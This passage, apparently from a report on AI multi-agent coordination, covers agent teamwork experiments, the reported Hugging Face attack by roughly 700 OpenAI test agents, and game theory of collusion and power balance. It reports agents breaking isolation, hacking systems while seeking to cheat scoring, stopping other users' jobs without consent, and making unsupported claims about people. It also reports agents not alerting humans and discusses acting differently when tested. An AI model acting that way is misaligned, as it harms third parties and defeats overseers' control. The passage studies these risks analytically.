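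The clinic, by contrast, failed because agents often did not make room for urgent patients. To do so, an agent had to move someone with a routine appointment, rebook that person and let them know. Agents on Opus 5 often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, and those on Sonnet 5 often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. Opus 5 teams succeeded less often when their agents could message each other directly (70%) than when they had only shared patient notes (81%). Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call raised the teams' success to 95%. The coordinator reached 84%, but it had not received these instructions.

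No single fix works for all poor teamwork among agents. The cause was a lack of leadership in one setting, bad timing in another and excessive caution in a third, so someone has to find the cause before choosing a fix. It may also be impossible to appoint a lead when the agents belong to people who don't know each other.

The scores leave out some things that users would care about. On the computing budget, agents using OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Agents using Sonnet 5 did this about once every two runs, and those using Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, because the score was the total value of finished work. In the group orders, agents using the two Claude models made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs. Sonnet 5 judged the consent and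 Opus 5 judged the claims, so each model judged its own runs as well as those of other models. Nobody checked their judgements against human judgements.

These results favour one decision-maker over several, at least on small tasks. The coordinator saw every request and had no rivals. But it also had no reason to favour one user over another, and one with such a reason would have been well placed to cheat the other users. Bostrom saw the same trade-off, on a larger scale, in a singleton.

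Sharing a goal does not always solve the problem either. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two coding agents working together did worse than one alone. By contrast, in Anthropic's simulated consultancy and software team, agents with different roles and a common goal found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

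In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two members of METR and one researcher from Redwood Research wrote it.

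The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not do. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be solved in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. The agents kept trying, looked for ways to cheat, came across the board and pooled their efforts.

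Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was scored. METR looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The agents believed that the scoring included a check that OpenAI's version did not have, so the attack did not improve their scores. Hundreds of them had picked up this mistaken belief from the same published paper or from one another, so this was also a correlated failure.

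One agent became a coordinator. It took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task but a smaller budget, and sent out hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it wrote about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that received them often passed work on to others, and 9 out of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents led the attack itself and divided it into "lanes".

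The agents also developed rules. They named owners for shared work and used "hold" and "veto" to stop one another. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as manipulative, and the first obeyed, even though the agents were using systems they had broken into. The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

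Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group. Certain experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chances, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had already lost its own chance and that the result could save hundreds of other agents. The first agent apparently decided to go ahead. METR saw almost no free-riding, where an agent uses what others have learned without contributing.

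OpenAI's agents formed a working coalition within hours, without any enforceable deal, and some gave up their own payoff for it. The ticket game would not have led anyone to expect this. Agents that cooperate this readily may avoid the waste of the ticket game, but people who were relying on the agents to act separately lose that protection.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, some called it unethical, and at least one refused to join. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

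It is unclear how much the group changed its members. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which it lets some agents delegate work and talk to one another. It also found that agents adopted one another's goals without much suspicion. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the 90% who joined came from an unusually willing group, and the figure is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same invitation.

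The agents knowingly broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the incident was not a systemic failure in the strict sense. It was closer to collusion, since OpenAI wanted them to work separately. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The problem may not be limited to OpenAI, as Anderson also describes agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute.

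METR's investigation had considerable limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigation did not cover what those agents did to OpenAI's own systems after July 13, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

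The investigators also relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and METR can't rule out that they sometimes misled it. The message count is therefore probably more reliable than the account of motives, which AI agents sorted and METR had little time to check.

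### How far the results carry over

Nearly all of these groups consisted of copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different histories and run on different models. This should reduce the number of identical mistakes, but it could make peace harder to reach, since a single agent can prevent a truce by refusing it. The 98% truce rate comes from runs where all three agents used Mythos 5, and it may not hold if one of them uses a model that tends to fight. Similarly, an agent on Opus 5 that never touches other users' jobs could lose out to one that does.

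The settings were also artificial. Agents in a four-hour experiment have no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no prospect of meeting again. Some results also depend heavily on the wording of instructions. In the clinic, a few sentences raised the teams' success by about 25 percentage points. The exact rates will probably not carry over to other settings, but the mechanisms behind them, such as ordering before reading the messages or relying on what everyone already knows, seem more likely to. The Hugging Face attack happened outside a simulation, but it started in a test with reduced safeguards and many impossible tasks.

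AI companies don't yet do much testing of how agents behave in groups. Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, and found only two kinds of test with several agents. One is a simulated vending-machine business in which agents compete, and the other is a basic set of group tests for Opus 5.

Tests on copies of one model may still be more realistic than they seem. The ten million Muse agents all come from Meta, and if most of them run on the same model, many purchases will be made by agents about as alike as the 30 that started the game project. Their users' different tastes and budgets will usually make the agents act differently, but these differences will matter much less when the users all want the same concert tickets at the same moment.

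## How could AI agents coordinate by means that people lack?

Two rivals who will never meet again have little reason to hold back, as in the ticket game. People usually solve this problem by dealing with each other repeatedly, so that a cheat has something to lose, or by signing contracts that a court will enforce. AI agents can do both, and they may also be able to read each other's code, infer from their own choice what a copy will choose, or build a joint successor that pursues both their goals.

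### The threat of future punishment

Suppose the two ticket agents meet every week, and each waits its turn until the other floods the site, then floods it every week from then on. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. An agent's patience, δ, is how much it values a payoff next week compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next week is worth 2.7 now. Any chance that the game will end lowers δ.

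An agent that keeps waiting gets 3 every week, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that floods gets 5 now and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. Flooding every week is still an equilibrium, so patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Language models from different companies and generations differ in how much they cooperate in repeated games, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

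Price-fixing works the same way. Suppose n sellers have equal costs and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all of them charge what a monopolist would, they split the monopoly profit M, and each earns M/n per round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of M for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and nobody earns anything. Keeping to the high price is worth M/n in every round, so collusion can last if

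(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, three sellers need a patience of at least 2/3, and eight need at least 7/8. These group sizes cover the range in Anthropic's experiment with simulated sellers. Collusion gets harder as the group grows because each seller's share of the profit shrinks while the gain from undercutting stays the same.

Patience here is measured per round, so it depends on how quickly rivals respond. Suppose a firm values next year's profit at 90% of this year's. If prices change once a year, it can collude in a group of up to ten. If its rivals answer a price cut within a day, its patience per round is about 0.9997, and the condition holds for more than 3,000 sellers. Such a large group would probably fail for other reasons, such as differing costs. Still, even very simple software makes collusion easier to sustain if it watches rivals'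 prices and reacts quickly.

Some evidence of this predates language models. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how each set its prices, because they had no list of adopters. Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In a 2020 version of the study, they reported that where exactly two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted.

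If the software had merely been better at judging demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. The pattern fits weaker competition much better, although it doesn't show how the programs weakened it. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

### Programs that read each other

People can also make promises that depend on what others do. A contract binds each party on condition that the other is bound too. For example, some shops promise to match any competitor's lower price. If every shop does this, no shop can win new customers by cutting its price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that such clauses can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

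Promises like these need a court or a reputation behind them, but Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that programs can do without either. Each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before acting. Suppose both ticket agents submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, flood."

Both then wait and get 3. If either agent submits a different program, the other's program floods, and the agent that switched gets at most 1. Both waiting is therefore stable, even though the agents meet only once. This is a program equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium among programs that can read one another's code before acting. Two people could each promise to cooperate if the other does, but neither can read the other's mind to check. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that programs can be transparent to one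 another "in a way humans cannot".

The same device can sustain many outcomes besides mutual waiting. A player's fallback is the most it can secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in the ticket game. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for any outcome that the players could produce by choosing separately, with or without randomness, as long as everyone gets at least their fallback. The programs specify the agreed outcome, and if one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish that player.

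Many of these outcomes are unfair. Suppose B always waits and A waits only half the time. A's expected payoff is then 4 and B's is 1.5. B has no reason to change its program, because the punishment for doing so would leave it with at most 1. Readable code makes a deal enforceable but does not determine which deal the agents reach, so a tougher bargainer could end up with most of the gains.

The fallback also protects only the players. Suppose every seller in a market submits a program that charges the monopoly price if all the programs match, and otherwise sells at cost. A seller that submits a different program to undercut the rest earns nothing, even in the first round. The patience condition no longer applies, so a group of any size can fix prices without expecting to meet again. Their customers submit no program, so the theorem does not cover their losses.

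Cooperation based on matching texts is brittle, though. An extra space or a translation into another programming language is enough to make two otherwise identical programs attack each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

One solution is to run the other program instead of comparing its text. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs of this kind, which respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same. If each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes. A little randomness fixes this. Suppose each program waits 5% of the time, and otherwise runs the other and copies its choice. The chain of runs then ends after 20 steps on average, and always ends in waiting.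 A program that always floods gets 1.2 on average against this one, compared with 3 for a program that cooperates.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues used mathematical proof instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. (In the ticket game, waiting is cooperating and flooding is defecting.) Such proofs are possible because logicians can translate a claim about what a program does into a claim about numbers. As long as the axioms never prove anything false, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

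Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though the situation seems circular because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. They can do so because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove "if a proof of S exists, then S is true", the system can also prove S itself.

Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

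1. Suppose a proof of S exists.
2. This gives a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first one cooperates. By the same reasoning, the second one does too.
3. So if a proof of S exists, S is true. This follows directly from the FairBots' code, so the axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

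The two FairBots don't need the same source code or even the same programming language to cooperate. Real programs have limited computing power and can't search for proofs forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two FairBots that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

A small change to FairBot's rule can turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. When one of these programs meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. Critch and two co-authors left this last pairing as an open problem in 2022. Duclaux, Formenti and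 colleagues (2026) settled it with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and gets 3, when it could have defected and got 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. So being readable helps agents whose cooperation depends on how others behave, but an agent that always cooperates could do very badly.

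Barasz and colleagues say this does not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate even if they meet only once, because the setup assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may need impossibly long computations. They also point out that cooperation is harder in larger groups. Two agents with a single obvious deal only need to trust each other, but three agents that must divide a prize by majority vote also have to agree on who gets what, and they can't learn how to do that from one another's code.

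### When the code is a neural network

The most serious objection is that today's AI agents run on neural networks, whose code is mostly billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Reading those numbers reveals little about what the agent will do, so FairBot could search for a very long time without proving anything useful about a language model.

An agent could avoid this by writing a short, readable program and letting the program act in its place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play this way. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time even with every name in the code scrambled.

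They then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs for a game with the same payoffs as the ticket game. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. The agents then saw each other's programs and wrote new ones, for ten matches in all. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where more successful types spread, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. But in a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types.

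These models could clearly understand code and respond to it, but it is less clear that reading code made them cooperate. The programs made most use of their opponents' code in the first match, and later relied mainly on simple tit-for-tat responses to the opponent's past behavior. Since each match lasted ten rounds, the ordinary threat of punishment in later rounds could explain much of the cooperation. A single-round game would separate the two explanations better.

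Handing the choice to a readable program also works only if that program controls what happens. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency doesn't help if an agent can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently. The opponent can't react to a swap it can't see, so the agent can choose whatever action suits it best. If both agents can do this, they are back in the ordinary ticket game and both flood. Testing has the same weakness, because an agent that can tell a test from the real thing could wait its turn in the test and flood afterwards. Tennenholtz's players avoid the problem because a shared computer runs exactly the programs that both sides have read. Real agents would need something equivalent, such as a neutral host that both trust.

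Agents may not need to understand each other fully. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that giving two agents a single number for how similar they are can support the same cooperative outcomes as giving them full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs that each received a signal of its opponent's identity, with transparency ranging from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. With one type of signal, programs that had to be 80% confident before cooperating never cooperated at a transparency of 0.47, but cooperated fully in every simulated population at 0.48. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at 0.14, while those that needed certainty required full transparency.

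If large networks behave like the toy programs Duclaux and colleagues studied, a small improvement in the tools for inspecting those networks could suddenly make cooperation possible, whether or not people want it. But large networks may well behave differently. The researchers acknowledge a gap between their programs and language models, and the exact thresholds depend on which eight programs they chose.

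Language models might also replace formal proof with judgement. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played randomly. Glass instead let players write their strategies in ordinary English. One player at a time decides whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all, and a language model reads both players' strategies to work out what the decider's strategy implies. Of nine strategies, sharing only with those who would share in return came first, always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last.

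Three different language models agreed on almost all the decisions, so this kind of reading seems fairly reliable. But when two strategies both amount to "share if the other would", sharing and taking are equally consistent with them, and the model chose sharing. It also applied every strategy as written, so nobody could publish one strategy and follow another. Judgement therefore helps an agent understand what another has committed to, but doesn't ensure that the other will do it.

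### Copies that choose alike

Agents that run on the same model may be able to cooperate without reading any code. Suppose ticket agent A believes that B is a copy that will make the same choice with probability p, and the opposite choice otherwise. If A waits, it can expect 3p, because it gets 3 when B also waits and 0 when B floods. If A floods, it can expect p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Waiting is better if

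3p > 5 − 4p, so p > 5/7, or about 71%.

The threshold depends on what B does when it doesn't match A. If B always floods in that case, A can expect 3p from waiting and 1 from flooding, so waiting is better for A whenever p is above 1/3.

This is evidential reasoning, which judges an action by what it indicates about the outcome. Causal decision theorists reject the inference because they judge an action only by what it causes. Two barometers in the same room agree, but pushing up the needle on one doesn't move the other's. Likewise, A's choice doesn't change B's, so flooding still leaves A better off whatever B does.

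Defenders of evidential reasoning point out that copies who follow it get 3 each, while copies who reason causally get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that the evidential pair did well because each had a cooperative partner, and that either of them would have got 5 by flooding. This reply is weakest for exact copies with identical inputs and no randomness. One can't flood while the other waits, because both run the same computation and must get the same answer.

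In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with slightly different payoffs from the ticket game. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected practically every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often arguing causally that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

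The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. They rarely mentioned the good of both players, and arguments that similar agents will choose alike became more common as the score rose. Most of these models are small or fairly old, and stronger ones may lean further towards this kind of reasoning. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential reasoning.

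The objection about neural networks is weaker here, since an agent needs only evidence that the other is similar, not an explanation of how it works. But agents may act on poor evidence. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told models that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the score as noise, but even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Someone who could fake such scores might get agents to cooperate with an opponent that planned to exploit them.

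Two agents on the same model may also have different instructions and histories, which can push p below the threshold. Similarity also doesn't help if the shared reasoning favours defection. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies matched one another by all defecting in the same round. Coordination is even harder in large groups. If each of nine other agents independently has a 95% chance of matching A's choice, the chance that all nine do is only 63%. Kundu and colleagues found much less cooperation when there were more than two players.

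### Merging goals

Two agents could replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both their goals, instead of trusting each other. In the usual proposal, the successor maximises a weighted sum, w times A's payoff plus (1 − w) times B's. In the ticket game, it would control both sets of requests. With equal weights, it would choose to wait on both, because payoffs of 3 and 3 add up to more than 5 and 0 or 1 and 1.

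Both get 3 from the merger if w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If w is above 0.6, 5w is more than 3, so the successor does better by flooding on A's behalf while B waits. B would then get 0, when it could have had 1 without a merger, so B should refuse. A should refuse any weight below 0.4 for the same reason.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using fixed weights when the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. In that case, a plan that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another, maximises a fixed weighted sum of their goals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when the parties have different beliefs, the weights must instead shift over time towards whoever predicted events better. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the rule for two players, which is to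 multiply each player's weight by the probability that player had given to what happened.

For example, suppose the ticket agents merge with equal weights before a band announces whether it will add a second show. A thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, and B thinks 30%. If the band adds the show, their weights shift to a ratio of 80 to 30, which gives A about 0.73. If not, the ratio is 20 to 70, which gives B about 0.78. Either way, one agent's weight is above 0.6, so the successor floods for that agent and leaves the other with nothing.

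Both agents would sign this deal because each expects more from it than the 3 it would get under fixed equal weights. A forecasts an 80% chance of getting 5, so it expects 4. B forecasts a 70% chance of getting 5, so it expects 3.5. The deal is effectively a bet in which each agent gives up influence in a future it considers unlikely. If they first pooled their information and came to agree on the odds, they would have nothing to bet on, and fixed weights would be enough.

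Over many events, these bets can concentrate control. Each time A gives twice as high a probability as B to what actually happens, A's weight doubles relative to B's. If they start with equal weights, the ratio after ten such events is 1,024 to 1. An equal merger between two powerful AI systems could therefore end up serving the better forecaster's goals almost entirely, even though B fully consented at the start. B would probably want to leave long before that, so the arrangement works only if neither party can undo it.

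People have rough equivalents, such as joint ventures and treaties, and Critch and Russell suggest that their result also applies to these. But a joint venture depends on managers who have their own aims, because its owners can't create someone who wants exactly the agreed mixture of goals.

AI agents might not be able to do so reliably either. If reading a network doesn't reveal how it will behave, A can't be sure that the successor gives its goals the promised weight. But the agents would be building the successor together, so each could inspect the training data, watch the training and run its own tests. That is much easier than judging a rival's finished network, but if B can alter the successor in a way that A can't detect, A still has to trust B. Even honest builders might fail, because training can produce goals that nobody intended. The weighted sum also works only if each agent has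 clear, consistent goals that can be written as numbers, which may not be true of current language models.

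## When does a balance of power hold in theory?

States have no court or police above them to enforce their agreements. Political scientists have long argued about whether rivals in that position can all survive when each looks after only itself, and in the 1980s some began using game theory to study the question. Their models usually describe states, but the reasoning applies to any parties that can fight, form alliances with and betray one another.

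### Power as a resource to divide

Two models from 1986 have nearly the same simple setup. Each actor holds a share of a single resource, which it both wants and fights with. Any coalition with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else and take their shares.

*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) assumes that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. In the model, leaders consider what position an alliance or war will leave them in before they join it. The model's two forms of stability match the two meanings of "stable" used so far, survival and fixed shares. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) calls a system with fixed shares "frozen".

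An actor is essential if its power can turn some losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose A, B, C and D hold 40, 30, 25 and 5 units of power. Any two of A, B and C can win without D, since even the weakest pair, B and C, has 55. None of the three can win with only D's help, since even A and D together have only 45. D is therefore not essential. The others can eliminate it and divide its 5 units however they like. Even if A takes all 5, it will have only 45, and B and C together will still have more than half. The others have no reason to defend D, because their safety doesn't depend on it.

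C is essential with 25. Like A with 40, it needs exactly one of the other large actors to win, so in that respect the two are equally well placed.

Now suppose there are three actors, A, B and C, with 40, 30 and 30. All three are essential, but they can still be in danger. B and C could attack A and take 20 each, which would leave them with 50 each and neither able to eliminate the other. An uneven split would leave one of them with more than half and able to eliminate the other, so this is the only split that both can safely accept.

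A can prevent the attack by ceding 20 to B first. That leaves A with 20, B with 50 and C with 30, and the system is frozen. A and C together have exactly half, which is not enough to win, so every winning coalition must include B. Neither A nor C will join a coalition in which B gains anything, because B would then have more than half and could eliminate its partner next. B won't join a coalition in which it gains nothing. If B or C is threatened instead, it can freeze the system by ceding 10 to A, which also leaves it with 20.

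This way out depends on the rules. In the game that Wagner (1986) analyses in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, actors can't give resources away. Seizing them takes time, and a victim can't resist two attackers at once. If A fights C, B can take A's resources unopposed. But as B approaches half of all resources, C has to change sides, because B could attack it next. A survives with whatever it still has then, which depends on how fast B can absorb resources and how long C needs to redirect its forces.

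Wagner accepts that A would lose less by ceding resources in advance if the rules allowed it, but this works only if C can't respond before the transfer is complete. If C can make a counter-offer, A and C will both prefer to join forces against B. Wagner suggests that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over dividing Germany may be a real case of allies who could not let each other gain too much from a defeated enemy.

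Wagner finds that systems of two to five actors can be stable, in the sense that their actors survive, and that a system of three is in one sense the most stable. Conflict of interest makes stability more likely because it sets attackers against each other in time to save the victim. Some distributions of power also lead to peace, and the more stable of these are unequal, as in the frozen system in which three actors have power of 20, 50 and 30. With only two actors, both are safe only if they are exactly equal in power.

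### Partners who would be next

In Wagner's game, a victim keeps part of its power because its attackers fall out with each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, study a harsher setting in which the losers lose everything and never return. The remaining actors share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power, and nobody can make binding promises about the future. The actors could be members of a junta or a committee.

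Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could remove the third and share more between them. But because their powers are unequal, the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. A therefore won't join B or C, and B won't join C, so all three stay. They form a self-enforcing coalition, which survives because no group within it could remove the rest and then hold together itself.

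If a fourth actor, D, arrives with a power of 10, it is stronger than any two of the others but weaker than all three together. D could join two of them to remove the third, but it would then be able to remove both its partners, so nobody joins it. A, B and C can trust one another because none of them is stronger than the other two combined. They have 12 against D's 10, so they remove D. If D had a power of 13, it would have removed all of them.

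Other sets of four turn out differently. The last row in this table comes from Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*.

| Powers | Who goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The strongest | Only the three weaker actors can trust one another |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | The weakest | Only the three stronger actors can trust one another, since 4 and 7 outweigh 10 |
| 3, 7, 11, 20 | Nobody | One member would dominate any smaller group |

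An actor might therefore gain by giving up power. Suppose D could permanently cut its power from 10 to 4.9. A and B would then slightly prefer D to C as a partner, because D would claim a smaller share of the benefits. They would remove C, and D would get 41% of the benefits, whereas it would have got nothing with a power of 10. Acemoglu and colleagues say that people may "give up their guns" for this reason.

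If all the actors have nearly equal power, a coalition is self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). A group of four, five or six can't last because three of its members can take over and then hold together. In a group of six, those three must be slightly stronger than the other three. A group of seven can last because a majority would need four, five or six members, and none of those groups could hold together afterwards.

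These coalitions survive small changes in power, but adding or removing a single member makes them break down. So the number of actors may matter more than their exact strengths.

Making agents harder to remove does not always protect them either. In the earlier example, A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and A is safe only because B fears that C would remove B next. If a winning side now needs more than 60% of the total power, C can no longer remove B, because C has only 56% of their combined power. B can then safely join C, and together they have 75% of the total, which is enough to remove A.

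### When the stronger side can lose

The stronger side always wins in these models. Polborn and Polborn drop this assumption. If the attackers have a combined strength of a and the defenders d, the attackers win with probability

aᵏ/(aᵏ + dᵏ),

where k measures how reliably strength decides a fight. If k is 2, a side that is twice as strong wins 80% of the time. If k is very large, the stronger side almost always wins.

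Suppose again that A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5, with k equal to 2. If B and C attack A, they have a 90% chance of winning. B knows that C will then turn on it, and that it has a 39% chance of winning that second fight. B's overall chance of ending up in sole control is therefore about 35%. Peace would give it only a third of the benefits, so it joins the attack.

If k is 4, the same plan gives B only 29%, so B refuses to join C. But B can instead attack C alone and let A decide what to do. A would prefer peace, which gives it 25%. Once the fight has started, though, A has a 19% chance of ending up in control if it helps B, 15% if it stays out and 11% if it helps C. So A helps B, and B ends up in control about 60% of the time. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, A keeps the peace by refusing to join a coalition, but here B can start the war without A's agreement.

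Polborn and Polborn find that for most values of k, no division of power among three actors is stable. A division can be stable only if k is intermediate and all three actors differ greatly in power.

Their examples suggest that real coalitions do break up in stages. In Rome's Second Triumvirate, Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three, in 36 BC, and Mark Antony did not intervene. Octavian then defeated Antony. After Lenin died in 1924, a committee of seven ruled the Soviet Union. Stalin first worked with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev. By 1930 he had expelled all six. Most of them had helped him against someone else first, which is hard to explain in a model where everyone foresees exactly who will win. They may have taken a gamble like B's or misjudged Stalin.

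### Power and possessions

Survival and peace are separate questions, because actors can fight many wars without any of them being eliminated, and an actor can give up everything without a fight. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, asks when two states will go to war over territory.

Some theorists hold that equal power keeps the peace because it restrains what each side demands. Others hold that a large lead keeps the peace because the weaker side would be foolish to resist. Powell notes that as a state gets weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more. These effects work against each other, so a model is needed to find out which is larger.

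In Powell's model, two states take turns proposing a division of the territory. Each can accept the other's proposal, make a counter-offer or attack, and the winner of a war takes everything. Let p be the first state's chance of winning a war, and q the share of the territory it already holds. If each state knew what a war would cost the other, they would never fight. A state that held more than its strength could defend would give up just enough to make an attack pointless. But each state knows only its own cost, so it has to guess how much to offer and will often accept some risk of war to avoid giving away too much.

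Suppose each state's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value of the whole territory. The chance of war is then

|p − q| − |p − q|²

for gaps of up to one half, and 1/4 for larger gaps.

For example, suppose the first state holds half the territory but would win a war 70% of the time. It gains from fighting if its cost is below 0.2, so if the second state offers nothing, the chance of war is 20%. The second state does best by offering nothing if its own cost is below 0.6. Above that, its best offer grows with its cost, and the chance of war falls steadily from 20% to zero, averaging 10%. The overall chance of war is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%, which matches the formula.

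In this model, the chance of war is zero when each state's share of the territory matches its chance of winning, even if one state is stronger. For example, it is zero if one state would win 80% of the time and already holds 80% of the territory. Two equally strong states that hold 80% and 20% still have a 21% chance of war. The ceiling of 1/4 depends on the assumed range of costs, but the zero result holds for any beliefs about costs, provided that neither state likes risk for its own sake.

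This could explain why statistical studies of war disagree. Some found equal power safer, some found a large lead safer, and some found no relationship. Powell notes that these studies generally did not control for what each side already held.

The model has only two states, their power is fixed, and gaining territory doesn't make them stronger. Conceding territory is therefore much safer than in Niou and Ordeshook's model, where ceding resources strengthens a rival. Adding a third state can also change the result. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) finds that with three bargainers, war can be an equilibrium even when nobody has private information and everyone can keep their promises.

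### Three powers in history

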